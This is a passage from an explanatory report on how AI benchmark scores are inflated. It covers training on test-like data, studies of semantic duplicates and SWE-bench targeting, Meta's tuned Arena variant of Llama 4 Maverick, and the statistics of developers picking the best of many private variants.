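| MMLU Pro (harder MMLU) | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

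Two follow-up experiments make it more likely that preparation was the cause. In one, the team used only older models and trained a copy of each on the task data for a single pass. The trained copies beat the untrained ones by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the gap between new and old models. Training both groups further erased this difference too.

The other follow-up changed the format of the questions. In ARC and HellaSwag, which test school science and common sense, the model normally rates how likely each answer is as a continuation of the question, without seeing a list of options. Newer models had no clear advantage in this format. When the team rewrote the same questions with a list of options to choose from, as in MMLU, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. When the team removed the list of options from MMLU, newer models' lead there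 nearly disappeared.

The newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions. Neither greater knowledge nor memorised test items explains the result well, since the questions had not changed.

### What equal preparation can and cannot remove

The method assumes that practice on a kind of task can raise a model's score only by a limited amount. Suppose the limit is 20 points. An older model with no practice scores 40, and a newer one that has already had most of the useful practice scores 58. If both are then trained on the task until their scores stop rising, both reach 60 and the 18-point gap disappears. If the newer model had also been 5 points better for some other reason, it would reach 65, leaving a gap of 5 points. The tester doesn't need to know how much practice either model had before. The paper compares this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners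 who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up.

Equal preparation works only if the extra training is enough to reach the ceiling. It probably was enough for MMLU and GSM8K, where the older models caught up, but this is less clear for the harder tests. MMLU Pro gives ten options per question, while most of the training questions had four. When the team cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Better-matched training data might have closed it completely, but the results are also consistent with a real advantage of a point or two for the newer models.

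The method cannot remove the effect of item leakage, because a model that has memorised test answers will still have them after more training. The gap closed anyway, which suggests that leakage was not the main reason for the newer models' lead.

The extra training may also remove real differences in ability. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems presumably teaches some mathematics as well as exam habits. If the newer models had become better at arithmetic reasoning, and the extra training then taught the older models the same skill, the gap would still have closed. So the GSM8K result shows that older models could catch up by training on task data, but it doesn't show that the newer models' lead was worthless. There is more reason to think the lead on MMLU was shallow, because the format experiment points directly to skill at multiple-choice questions.

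Accuracy still rose with training compute after the adjustment, and the fitted equation explained 98.9% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94.3%. The adjustment removed the apparent gain in efficiency, meaning the improvement in accuracy at a fixed amount of compute. The method can therefore also be used to correct estimates of progress.

All 56 models predate the first reasoning models, and the main experiment concerns pretraining data. The team found similar results for 36 instruction and chat models, but those also date from June 2024 or earlier. Separate experiments are needed to test whether the results hold for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

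### Training on the test itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, ran such an experiment with an unusual control group. Many older benchmarks come in two parts, a training set and a test set. The team trained one copy of a model on the training set and another copy directly on the test set, then gave both copies the test. The second copy, which they call the oracle, is a deliberate cheat. They define the Oracle Performance Gap as

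OPG = (P_oracle − P_train) / P_oracle

where P_oracle and P_train are the two copies' scores on the test. If the cheat scores 80% and the honest copy 60%, the gap is 25%. If both score 80%, it is zero.

The main experiments used two small Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the GRPO algorithm. These are the results for the larger one:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on the training set | Trained on the test set | Gap |
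|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (Spanish medical exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

The gap also stayed small with a different algorithm, with a Llama model, and on other medical and logic questions.

On these tests, a developer who can train on similar questions has nothing to gain from training on the test questions themselves. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 23 points on HeadQA without training on any test questions.

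Chen and colleagues go further and take a near-zero gap as a sign that the test can no longer separate generalisation from pattern matching. But the gap would also be zero if a method taught the model medicine perfectly, or if the method were bad at memorising. Reinforcement learning may be bad at memorising, since the model is rewarded for right answers but never sees a solution. The paper contrasts its results with learning from worked examples, where the gap reached 36%. However, most of the models in that comparison ended up worse than before training, so the 36% gap is weak evidence of what a normal gap would be. On MATH, the larger model fell from 68.8% to 42.0% after imitating worked solutions from the training set, and to 64.2% even when it trained on the test.

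In the same paper, the larger model already reached 72.9% when trained on only a tenth of the HeadQA training set. It seems unlikely that it learned enough medicine from so few questions to explain a 20-point gain. It probably learned to make better use of its existing knowledge, for instance by reasoning before choosing an option.

The team then looked for weaknesses that the ordinary scores did not reveal. They pooled 44,785 problems, used a program to measure their similarity in meaning, and trained each model on 2,000 problems from one narrow cluster. They tested the models on five groups of 80 problems, each further from the training material than the last. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the nearest group, then 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25, and lost 2.5 on the furthest. The smaller model went from a gain of 2.25 to a loss of 3.75. The paper calls the losses an inversion, but with 80 problems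 per group they amount to two or three questions. The steady decline in both models' gains is better evidence than the losses, although both models took the same five tests, so an odd selection of problems would have affected both.

In another stress test, the team rewrote problems so that a familiar rule no longer held. One problem told the model to add and subtract before multiplying and dividing. Under that rule, (3x − 2)/(x − 2) equals 3 when x is 0, but the model applied the normal order and answered 1. The larger model scored 41.2% on such problems, against 74.8% on ordinary ones. This shows that the model often ignored unusual instructions, but not that reinforcement learning caused it to, because the team did not report the model's score on the rewritten problems before training.

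### Test questions in other words

The honest copies in that experiment trained on questions that the benchmark's builders had set aside for training. Real training data can contain a test question in different words, like the barrel problem that repeats the tank problem. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

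They searched for such items in all the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, one of the few recent models with published training data. A program picked out the training items closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model then judged whether each posed the same problem. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of contest problems from the website CodeForces. Developers' usual filters mostly match shared strings of text, and none that they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

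The team also found that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data. Olmo's developers have since fixed this.

The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds. One of the exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Programmers write this function often, so any large collection of code will contain it, and a model that learns it from such code has learned something useful. The definition also covers training items that pose a more general problem than the test question, and training on those is close to ordinary teaching.

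To measure the effect on scores, the team split three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on exact or reworked copies of one half. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the worked solutions. The team then tested Olmo 3 on both halves and on a related benchmark.

| Benchmark and training material | Copied half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% (TrueDetective) |
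| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, reworked copies (best version) | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, no training | – | 36.9% | 50.1% (ARC-Challenge) |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP, no training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% (HumanEval) |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, reworked copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

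The most striking result is on MuSR, where accuracy rose by almost 22 points on questions the model had not seen in any form, as much as it rose on questions the model had seen. Training on items that were similar only in topic hardly helped, so the model must have learned something more specific, presumably how MuSR's stories and their solutions are constructed. Some of the gain may also come from imitating a much stronger model's reasoning, since a better teacher model produced larger gains.

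Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the gains mostly do not transfer to similar benchmarks, a pattern they call shallow generalisation. The evidence for this half of the claim is weaker, as they partly acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test was probably too hard to show a modest improvement in reasoning. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval is the only close match. Training on reworked copies of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the score on MBPP itself, while training on exact copies lowered the HumanEval score by 6 points. Neither figure is precise, because each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, but HumanEval is the best control in the study and its results point towards transfer.

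The team also tested a more realistic share of duplicates. From the MBPP results, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 post-training examples duplicate any given test item. They applied this rate to MuSR by mixing four reworked copies of each of 125 questions into 10,000 ordinary training examples. Compared with training on ordinary examples alone, this raised three models' scores on the other half of MuSR by 9.9 to 11.4 points. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the comparison model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0% in the later stages of training.

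The amount of duplication was more realistic for some benchmarks than for others. The estimate comes from simple Python exercises, while the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Because the team copied 125 questions at once, the copies made up 5% of the training data. A developer who trained on synthetic tasks modelled on a benchmark could easily reach that share, but accidental overlap probably would not, at least for a benchmark as unusual as MuSR.

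### Training for SWE-bench, testing on Django

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, an August 2026 study of coding models, uses better-matched controls. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at the software company JetBrains, built three new tests from Django, the Python web framework that supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model writes the body of a function from its description in the first test, finishes a half-written function in the second, and finds and repairs a broken function in the third. If training for SWE-bench makes a model better at working with code, it should also help with other tasks on the same code.

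The team tested seven public models whose developers had trained them on records of SWE-bench-style bug fixing. The table shows each model's change in points from the model its developer started with. The last column is LiveCodeBench, whose problems are self-contained.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Finish | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
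| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Scores on the other tests fell in 18 of 28 cases. The results in the repair column are the most surprising, because these models were trained to repair code. The developers themselves reported the gains in the first column, which are many times larger than any gain in the other columns.

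Six of the seven models improved at writing functions, which is slight evidence of transfer. But the Django tests have 359 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The first four models in the table also share a starting model, so if its score was low by chance, all four would appear to have improved.

The team also trained two models on each of the Django tasks separately. Every model improved on the task it was trained on, by between 5.3 and 23.1 points, but scores fell in 13 of the 18 comparisons on other tasks. The worst decline was in a 7-billion-parameter model trained to finish functions, whose score at writing them fell from 52.9% to 19.8%. The paper attributes this to the model becoming stuck in one output format rather than losing its ability to program.

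This distinction also matters for the released models. Shibaev and colleagues gave them a single attempt, without the agent software in which they had learned to work. A model that fixes bugs by searching files and running tests over many turns cannot use those skills when it has to answer straight away. A programmer who runs it in the right software would presumably still benefit from them. The results therefore strongly support the paper's main argument, that a SWE-bench score should not be called a measure of general coding ability, but they are weaker evidence that the training taught nothing of wider use. Shibaev and colleagues accept that stronger models tend to beat weaker ones on most tasks, and that the problem is greatest when comparing models with similar scores.

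### Whether narrow data does lasting harm

In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether later, more varied training repairs any damage that narrow training does to a model's other abilities. They pretrained a model with 0.6 billion parameters under several conditions. One run used varied data throughout. Another replaced the data for the first half of training with a random tenth of it, repeated ten times. In a third, a language model had rewritten the first half's data into plainer and more common forms, for example by converting programs into a single programming language. The second half used the same varied data in every run.

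The team judged the results by the share of the model's weight matrices that had a statistical pattern earlier research associates with good training. At the end, this share was 78.6% with varied data, 81.3% after repetition and 77.2% after rewriting. They concluded that a model recovers from repetition but not fully from a loss of variety.

This is weak evidence that training towards benchmarks inflates scores. The lasting gap is 1.4 percentage points, whereas a run that changed only the learning rate (the size of each training step) ended at 61.2%. The main results include no benchmark scores for these runs, so they can't show a score rising while wider ability stayed the same. The team also didn't aim the narrowed data at any particular benchmark.

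Zou and colleagues also compare released models that process images. AndesVL-4B scores 96.0% on a test of reading documents, slightly above Qwen3-VL-4B's 95.3%, but only 27.1% on a test of visual mathematics, where Qwen3-VL-4B scores 51.6%. AndesVL-4B's uneven scores could be explained equally well by its developer targeting document benchmarks or by its developer serving customers who need to read documents. The two models also differ in many other ways.

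### Where the training did carry over

The best evidence for the generality view remains the coding experiment from the first section, in which scores rose on six outside benchmarks. This can be reconciled with the Django results because most of the six benchmarks shared a format with the training tasks, whereas the Django tests removed the agent software and required a different kind of answer. A model could learn a good deal about working through a codebase with tools, and score much higher on benchmarks in the training format, without improving on the Django tests.

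The training method may matter too. DeepSWE-Preview, which did best on the Django tests, was trained with reinforcement learning. It gained 19.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, improved on all three Django tasks and lost less than a point on LiveCodeBench. The team's own Django training made models imitate correct answers, which forces them towards one particular way of responding. Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts, so it probably changes its other behaviour less. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a single model with a different starting point from the other six.

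Some of the results from Chen and colleagues also suggest more transfer than the paper's title implies. They sorted mathematics problems into five difficulty levels and trained separate models on each. On a new test with equal numbers of problems from every level, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 69.0% before training, 72.0% after training on the easiest problems and 78.5% after training on the hardest. Training on hard problems thus helped with easier ones. However, the team picked the version of each model that scored highest on this same test, which inflates the gains somewhat. The 7-billion-parameter model also gained only 2.5 points from training on the hardest problems.

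All of these gains are between similar tasks, from code to code or from mathematics to mathematics. The generality view would have much more support if, for example, reinforcement learning on mathematics made a model better at summarising contracts, but none of these experiments shows a gain of that kind. The view remains possible, though the experiments support only a limited version of it, in which practice helps with similar tasks and the benefit shrinks as the tasks become less alike.

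### From small models to frontier training

Frontier developers train much larger models on thousands of environments at once. Some of the results above probably apply to those models better than other results do.

The damage to other skills is probably the result that applies least to frontier models. A model trained on only one task can get stuck in one format, as the small coding models did, but a model trained on bug fixing, chat, spreadsheets and mathematics together has to use the right format for each. Frontier developers also test for lost skills and can add training data to restore them.

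The extra gain on the targeted benchmark seems more likely to persist. In the MuSR experiments, training only on copies raised the score on the other half by about 20 points, and training on a mixed set with 5% copies still raised it by about 10. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but mixing in other data clearly did not remove the effect. If both expectations are right, targeting will be harder to notice in frontier models than in small ones, because a benchmark score can rise too fast without any other score falling.

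Transfer could be stronger in larger models, which would reduce the problem. In the test with increasingly distant problems, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 5 points on the middle group, while the 3-billion-parameter model gained nothing. If transfer keeps growing with size, narrow practice might improve a frontier model on a wide range of tasks. But both models are tiny by current standards, and two results are too few to extrapolate to models a hundred or more times larger.

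Breadth also makes the results harder to interpret, since a model that improves on hundreds of benchmarks may simply have practised for each one. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this task-by-task view as an objection to their own work. They accept that it might be right, but reply that developers should then say openly that they no longer separate training from testing. They add that such a model may still fail on truly new tasks.

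Equal preparation is hard to apply to closed frontier models because outsiders cannot train them on 600,000 practice problems of their choice. A developer could get a more direct answer by training the same model twice, once with its full set of environments and once without any that resemble SWE-bench. If the full version did 15 points better on SWE-bench and 12 points better on unfamiliar coding work, most of the benefit of those environments would be general, whereas if the gain on unfamiliar work were only 2 points, most of it would be targeting. A second full-scale run would be expensive, but developers already compare data mixtures on smaller models, and even a medium-sized version would be more informative about frontier training than any of the experiments above.

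## Models tuned for leaderboards

In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena ranking that it had earned with a different model from the one it released. This was a rare case in which outsiders could see a large developer tuning a model for a public ranking.

### Blind votes and Arena scores

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, or declares a tie. There is no answer key, and visitors can ask anything, so developers cannot simply train a model on the test questions and answers.

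The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used for ranking players in sports. Each model *i* has a strength πᵢ, and its chance of beating model *j* is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The site finds the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them into points on a scale like chess ratings. A model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them, which is 64% for a 100-point lead and 52% for a 17-point lead.

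The method can compare two models that were never matched directly, as long as they have opponents in common. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that it assumes each rating comes from an unbiased sample of votes and the mix of prompts stays the same. The second assumption is doubtful because prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that the site retired early was therefore rated on a rather different mix of prompts than later models were.

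### Two versions of Maverick

Meta's press release for Llama 4 Maverick highlighted an Arena score of 1417, which placed the model second, below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that, according to the fine print, the score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had "optimized for conversationality". Developers could download only a different version of Maverick.

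The Arena responded within days, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher. It said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the votes and added the released version to the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) gives the resulting ranks:

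| Version of Maverick | Arena rank |
|---|---|
| Experimental | 2nd |
| Experimental, adjusted for style | 5th |
| Released | 32nd |

In the published votes, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The Arena's "style control" is meant to remove the effect of length and formatting, but the model dropped only three places when it was applied. The adjustment may miss much of what voters like, such as a friendly tone, or the tuned version may also have given better answers. The gap of 30 places also exaggerates the difference in scores, because many models in the middle of the table scored nearly the same.

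Meta did not deny the tuning. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained on test sets. Both statements could be true, since a developer can tune a model to please voters without training it on test questions.

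Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke more frankly later that month in Patel's interview *Mark Zuckerberg*. He said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released model had no such tuning. He added that optimising too much for this kind of ranking had "led us astray" and had not produced the best product. This is an unusually clear description of Goodhart's law from a developer, although Zuckerberg was also explaining why the released model ranked 35th.

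Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said Meta's team improved its scores by using different models for different benchmarks, which Meta had admitted only for the Arena. LeCun was leaving to found his own company, so he had little reason to protect Meta's reputation and perhaps some reason to criticise it. Still, his account is consistent with what Meta had already admitted.

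### Twenty-seven private variants

Meta had other unreleased models on the site besides the experimental Maverick. Singh and colleagues sampled about 5,800 Arena battles between January and March 2025 and traced the unnamed models through their answers about their own identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for vision. They found 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

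A developer could test many variants and publish only the score of the one it released. Singh and colleagues call this an "unstated policy" that favoured a few companies. LMArena rejected the charge in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that its rules had been public since March 2024 and applied to everybody. Each side is partly right. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, published a policy that month allowing anonymous tests of unreleased models, with results shared privately. But in its reply LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants at once, and its amended *Chatbot Arena Policy* now does so.

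Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and has its own models on the Arena. They disclose that the study grew out of a complaint that the site was showing one of those models too rarely. Cohere also ran private tests, four of them for the study. The Arena counts nine when vision models are included, two to three times as many as it counts for xAI or OpenAI. These facts don't undermine the count of 27, which the Arena did not dispute in its reply, but they are a reason for caution about the paper's estimates of how much the tests helped.

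Private testing can raise a score because the developer may pick a variant that scored well by chance, or may learn what voters like and change the model accordingly.

### How much luck can add

Suppose a developer submits N equally good variants and publishes the highest rating. Each rating is the true strength β plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The expected best rating is then

E[best] = β + c_N · σ

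where c_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten variants c_N is about 1.54, so if the noise is 20 points, the developer gains 31 points without improving anything. For 27 variants it is about 2.0.

When a model faces opponents of similar strength, its win rate after *n* votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n. One percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the noise in the model's rating is roughly 347/√n points, if one ignores ties and treats the opponents' ratings as exact.

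| Votes per variant | Noise (points) | Gain from best of 10 | Gain from best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 31 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 10 | 13 |

By late 2025 the Arena required at least 1,000 votes before it listed a model, according to LMArena, so the figures in the lower two rows are more realistic. The Arena estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, while the rough formula gives 14.

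Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting the same 8-billion-parameter vision model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models scored between them. The Arena correctly objected that the margins of error overlap. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points, so two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. But this supports the paper's argument as much as the Arena's, because a developer who can keep the higher score and discard the lower one benefits from the noise.

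The paper's simulation gives much larger gains but reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The Arena replied that the simulated spread was arbitrary. For 10 variants to yield 100 points, the spread would have to be about 65 points, several times the noise from 1,000 votes, so most of it would need to come from real differences between the variants.

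A lucky gain in rating also shrinks as more votes come in. If a variant gains 17 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes and then collects 9,000 new ones, less than 2 of those points remain in the pooled rating. The lucky gain is largest at launch, when the company is advertising the score.

Real differences do not fade in this way. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, a gap of about twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. The Arena considers this a benefit of private testing, because it helps developers find their best model. That is fair if voters' taste matches what users need. Otherwise, choosing among 27 variants slowly tunes a model to the Arena.

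Nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows the scores of the 27 variants, so outsiders cannot tell how much luck contributed to the 1417 points. Luck cannot explain the whole gap between the two Mavericks, though, because they were different models with visibly different styles.

### Training on Arena data

A developer with many models on the site also collects many prompts. Companies that connect their models to the Arena through their own software see every prompt those models receive, while others can ask for up to 20% of the data on their models. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined.

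The Arena disputed the shares, saying that open models account for 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. The disagreement is mostly over categories. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and lists open-weight models such as Llama separately. Together, the two groups account for 38.6%.

Old prompts help predict new ones. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To find out how much a developer could gain from Arena data, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, replacing part of the usual training data with material from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o choosing between each copy's answer and one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

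| Arena share of training data | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

This is evidence of tuning rather than luck, since each copy's behaviour changed and the researchers did not pick the best of many. The paper reports a relative improvement of 112%. The Arena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of prompts and no human voters, so the result does not show a gain of that size on the Arena itself. That objection to the number is reasonable, but ArenaHard rankings agree closely with Arena rankings, and it would be surprising if a doubled win rate on Arena prompts brought no benefit with Arena voters.

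The claim that the gains do not carry over is less well supported, because it rests largely on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Learning to write better chat answers should hardly affect a model's MMLU score, even if it makes the model more helpful to everyone who chats with it. Ordinary requests from people who do not use the Arena would have been a better control. The result does show that a model can more than double its win rate on a preference test while its score on a knowledge test stays about the same.

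### Changes to the rules

Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to forbid developers from withdrawing scores, to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time, and to treat all companies' models alike in sampling and removal. The Arena has tightened its rules in other ways. In its 2025 reply, it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The current policy (Arena, 2026) addresses the Maverick problem by requiring a developer who wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. The Arena removes the model if the two differ.

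These rules make it much riskier for a developer to swap models, and fresh votes remove the effect of luck. But the rules do little to stop a company from tuning the model it releases to please Arena voters. Companies can also still test many variants to find the best one, as Arena tells its visitors. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, complains that Arena's first replies did not address this cherry-picking. He suggests a footnote for each top model giving the number of variants its developer tested and their scores, which would let readers correct for luck themselves.

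### Reaching the top of a combined ranking

Many rankings combine scores from dozens of datasets, which should make them harder to game. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) work out how many of those datasets a developer must train on to take first place. They treat the ranking as an election in which each dataset is a voter and each model a candidate. A developer who trains on a dataset "bribes" that voter to put its model first.

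The number of subjects whose test questions a model must train on to top a leaderboard depends on how the ranking combines scores. Suppose it uses the plain average over 57 subjects, and a model trails the leader by 3 points, or 3 × 57 = 171 points in total. If the model scores 60% on its weakest subjects, training on their test questions could raise each score by as much as 40 points, so five subjects could be enough to take the lead.

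A ranking by mean win rate depends only on how many rivals a model beats on each subject. A model that already beats 18 of 21 rivals on a subject can overtake only three more there, however much its score rises. To move up the ranking, the developer therefore has to spread its effort over many more subjects.

Gordienko and colleagues computed the exact minimum for every model on two real leaderboards. One ranks 22 models on MMLU, and the other ranks 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the minimum for the median model.

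| Way of combining scores | MMLU (57 subjects) | BBH (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of head-to-head comparisons | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Models near the top need training on far fewer subjects than the median model to take the lead. When models are ranked by average score, three of the 22 MMLU models (14%) could lead after training on at most five subjects. Under mean win rate, only one model (5%) could, presumably the one already in first place. A drawback of mean win rate is that adding or removing other models can change which model ranks first.

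The paper also proves that finding the cheapest set of datasets is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method does it quickly in every case. This difficulty offers little practical protection, since the team found exact solutions for both real leaderboards with standard software.

The analysis assumes complete item leakage, where a model scores 100% on every dataset it trains on and its other scores stay the same. Benchmark targeting usually raises a score by less (the gain on the Spanish medical exams was 23 points, to 75%), so a developer would have to target more datasets. But practice on one subject may also raise scores on related subjects, which would reduce the number needed. A developer with thousands of training environments may cover most of the datasets, in which case even ranking by mean win rate would not protect the leaderboard.

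### Tuned harnesses in 2026

In September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models within about a week, and the dispute over their scores concerned the harness. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the launch tables. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the companies reported 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1. These scores did not come from a common test, because each company had tested its own model in its own way and taken many of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards or the rivals' own announcements.

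Marie objects that a company can spend weeks finding the best harness and settings for its new model, then compare the result with older figures that nobody optimised similarly. Test conditions for the scores in the tables appear to have differed a lot. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models.

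Meta reported much higher scores for its rivals than Anthropic did for the same models, so this is not simply a company making competitors look bad. Both companies put Opus 5 ahead, which fits Hardt's view that rankings are more reliable than scores. But a reader who compared a model's score in one table with its score in the other could mistake a difference of more than 20 points for an improvement in the model. Marie does not show how much any company gained from tuning its harness, and outsiders could find out only by running all four models under the same conditions.

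### Preference votes and reasoning

The Arena is a poor guide to gains in reasoning even when nobody games it. Voters can easily judge whether an answer is clear and friendly, but many cannot check a long proof. The site also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out most work on large documents or codebases. In April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked only 20th on the Arena, but Willison notes that it was the most used model that month on OpenRouter, a service companies use to switch between models for real work. Price and a few large customers can also distort usage figures, but OpenRouter's users had a practical reason to choose well.

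The released Maverick also looked better on tests with fixed answers than on the Arena. At release, it ranked 15th of 101 models on the capability index in Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The Decoder reports that it was slightly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Artificial Analysis's index of seven standard tests. The lists contain different models, so the ranks are not directly comparable, but Maverick's 32nd place on the Arena clearly did not mean that 31 models reasoned better.

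The Maverick affair is therefore strong evidence that a large developer was willing and able to tune a model for a ranking, but much weaker evidence about how much such tuning raises scores on mathematics or coding benchmarks. A friendly tone doesn't improve a score when a program checks the answers, though other superficial habits can. After the Llama 4 release, Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", which its grader had been rejecting. Maverick's index score rose by one point, while the score of Scout, a smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43. Meta could have gained most of those seven points by training Scout to use the expected format, without making it any better at reasoning.

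## How released models do on altered and private tests

Outsiders can't retrain Meta's or DeepSeek's models, but they can alter a public benchmark's tasks so that the known solutions no longer fit, or use tasks that nobody has published. If a model's score then falls by more than the extra difficulty explains, part of the original score came from familiarity with the benchmark. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a new set of school maths problems in the style of GSM8K, and looked for models that were less accurate on it than on GSM8K. More recent tests of this kind use long programming tasks, where developers now compete hardest.

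### MaxxBench

MaxxBench is an altered version of DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks in 91 open-source projects. (The model DeepSWE-Preview, mentioned earlier, is unrelated.) Datacurve, a start-up that sells coding data to AI labs, made DeepSWE, according to Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself*. Epoch AI explains that the tasks are new rather than adapted from past bug fixes, and that their solutions were never added to the public projects. A hand-written checker tests what the finished program does, however the agent wrote it. The tasks average 668 changed lines across seven files, compared with roughly 120 lines for SWE-bench, according to Mentat.

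Using new tasks protects a benchmark only until the tasks are released. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, took the DeepSWE tasks from a Git repository with a release dated 1 June 2026, and any developer could have taken them from that date.

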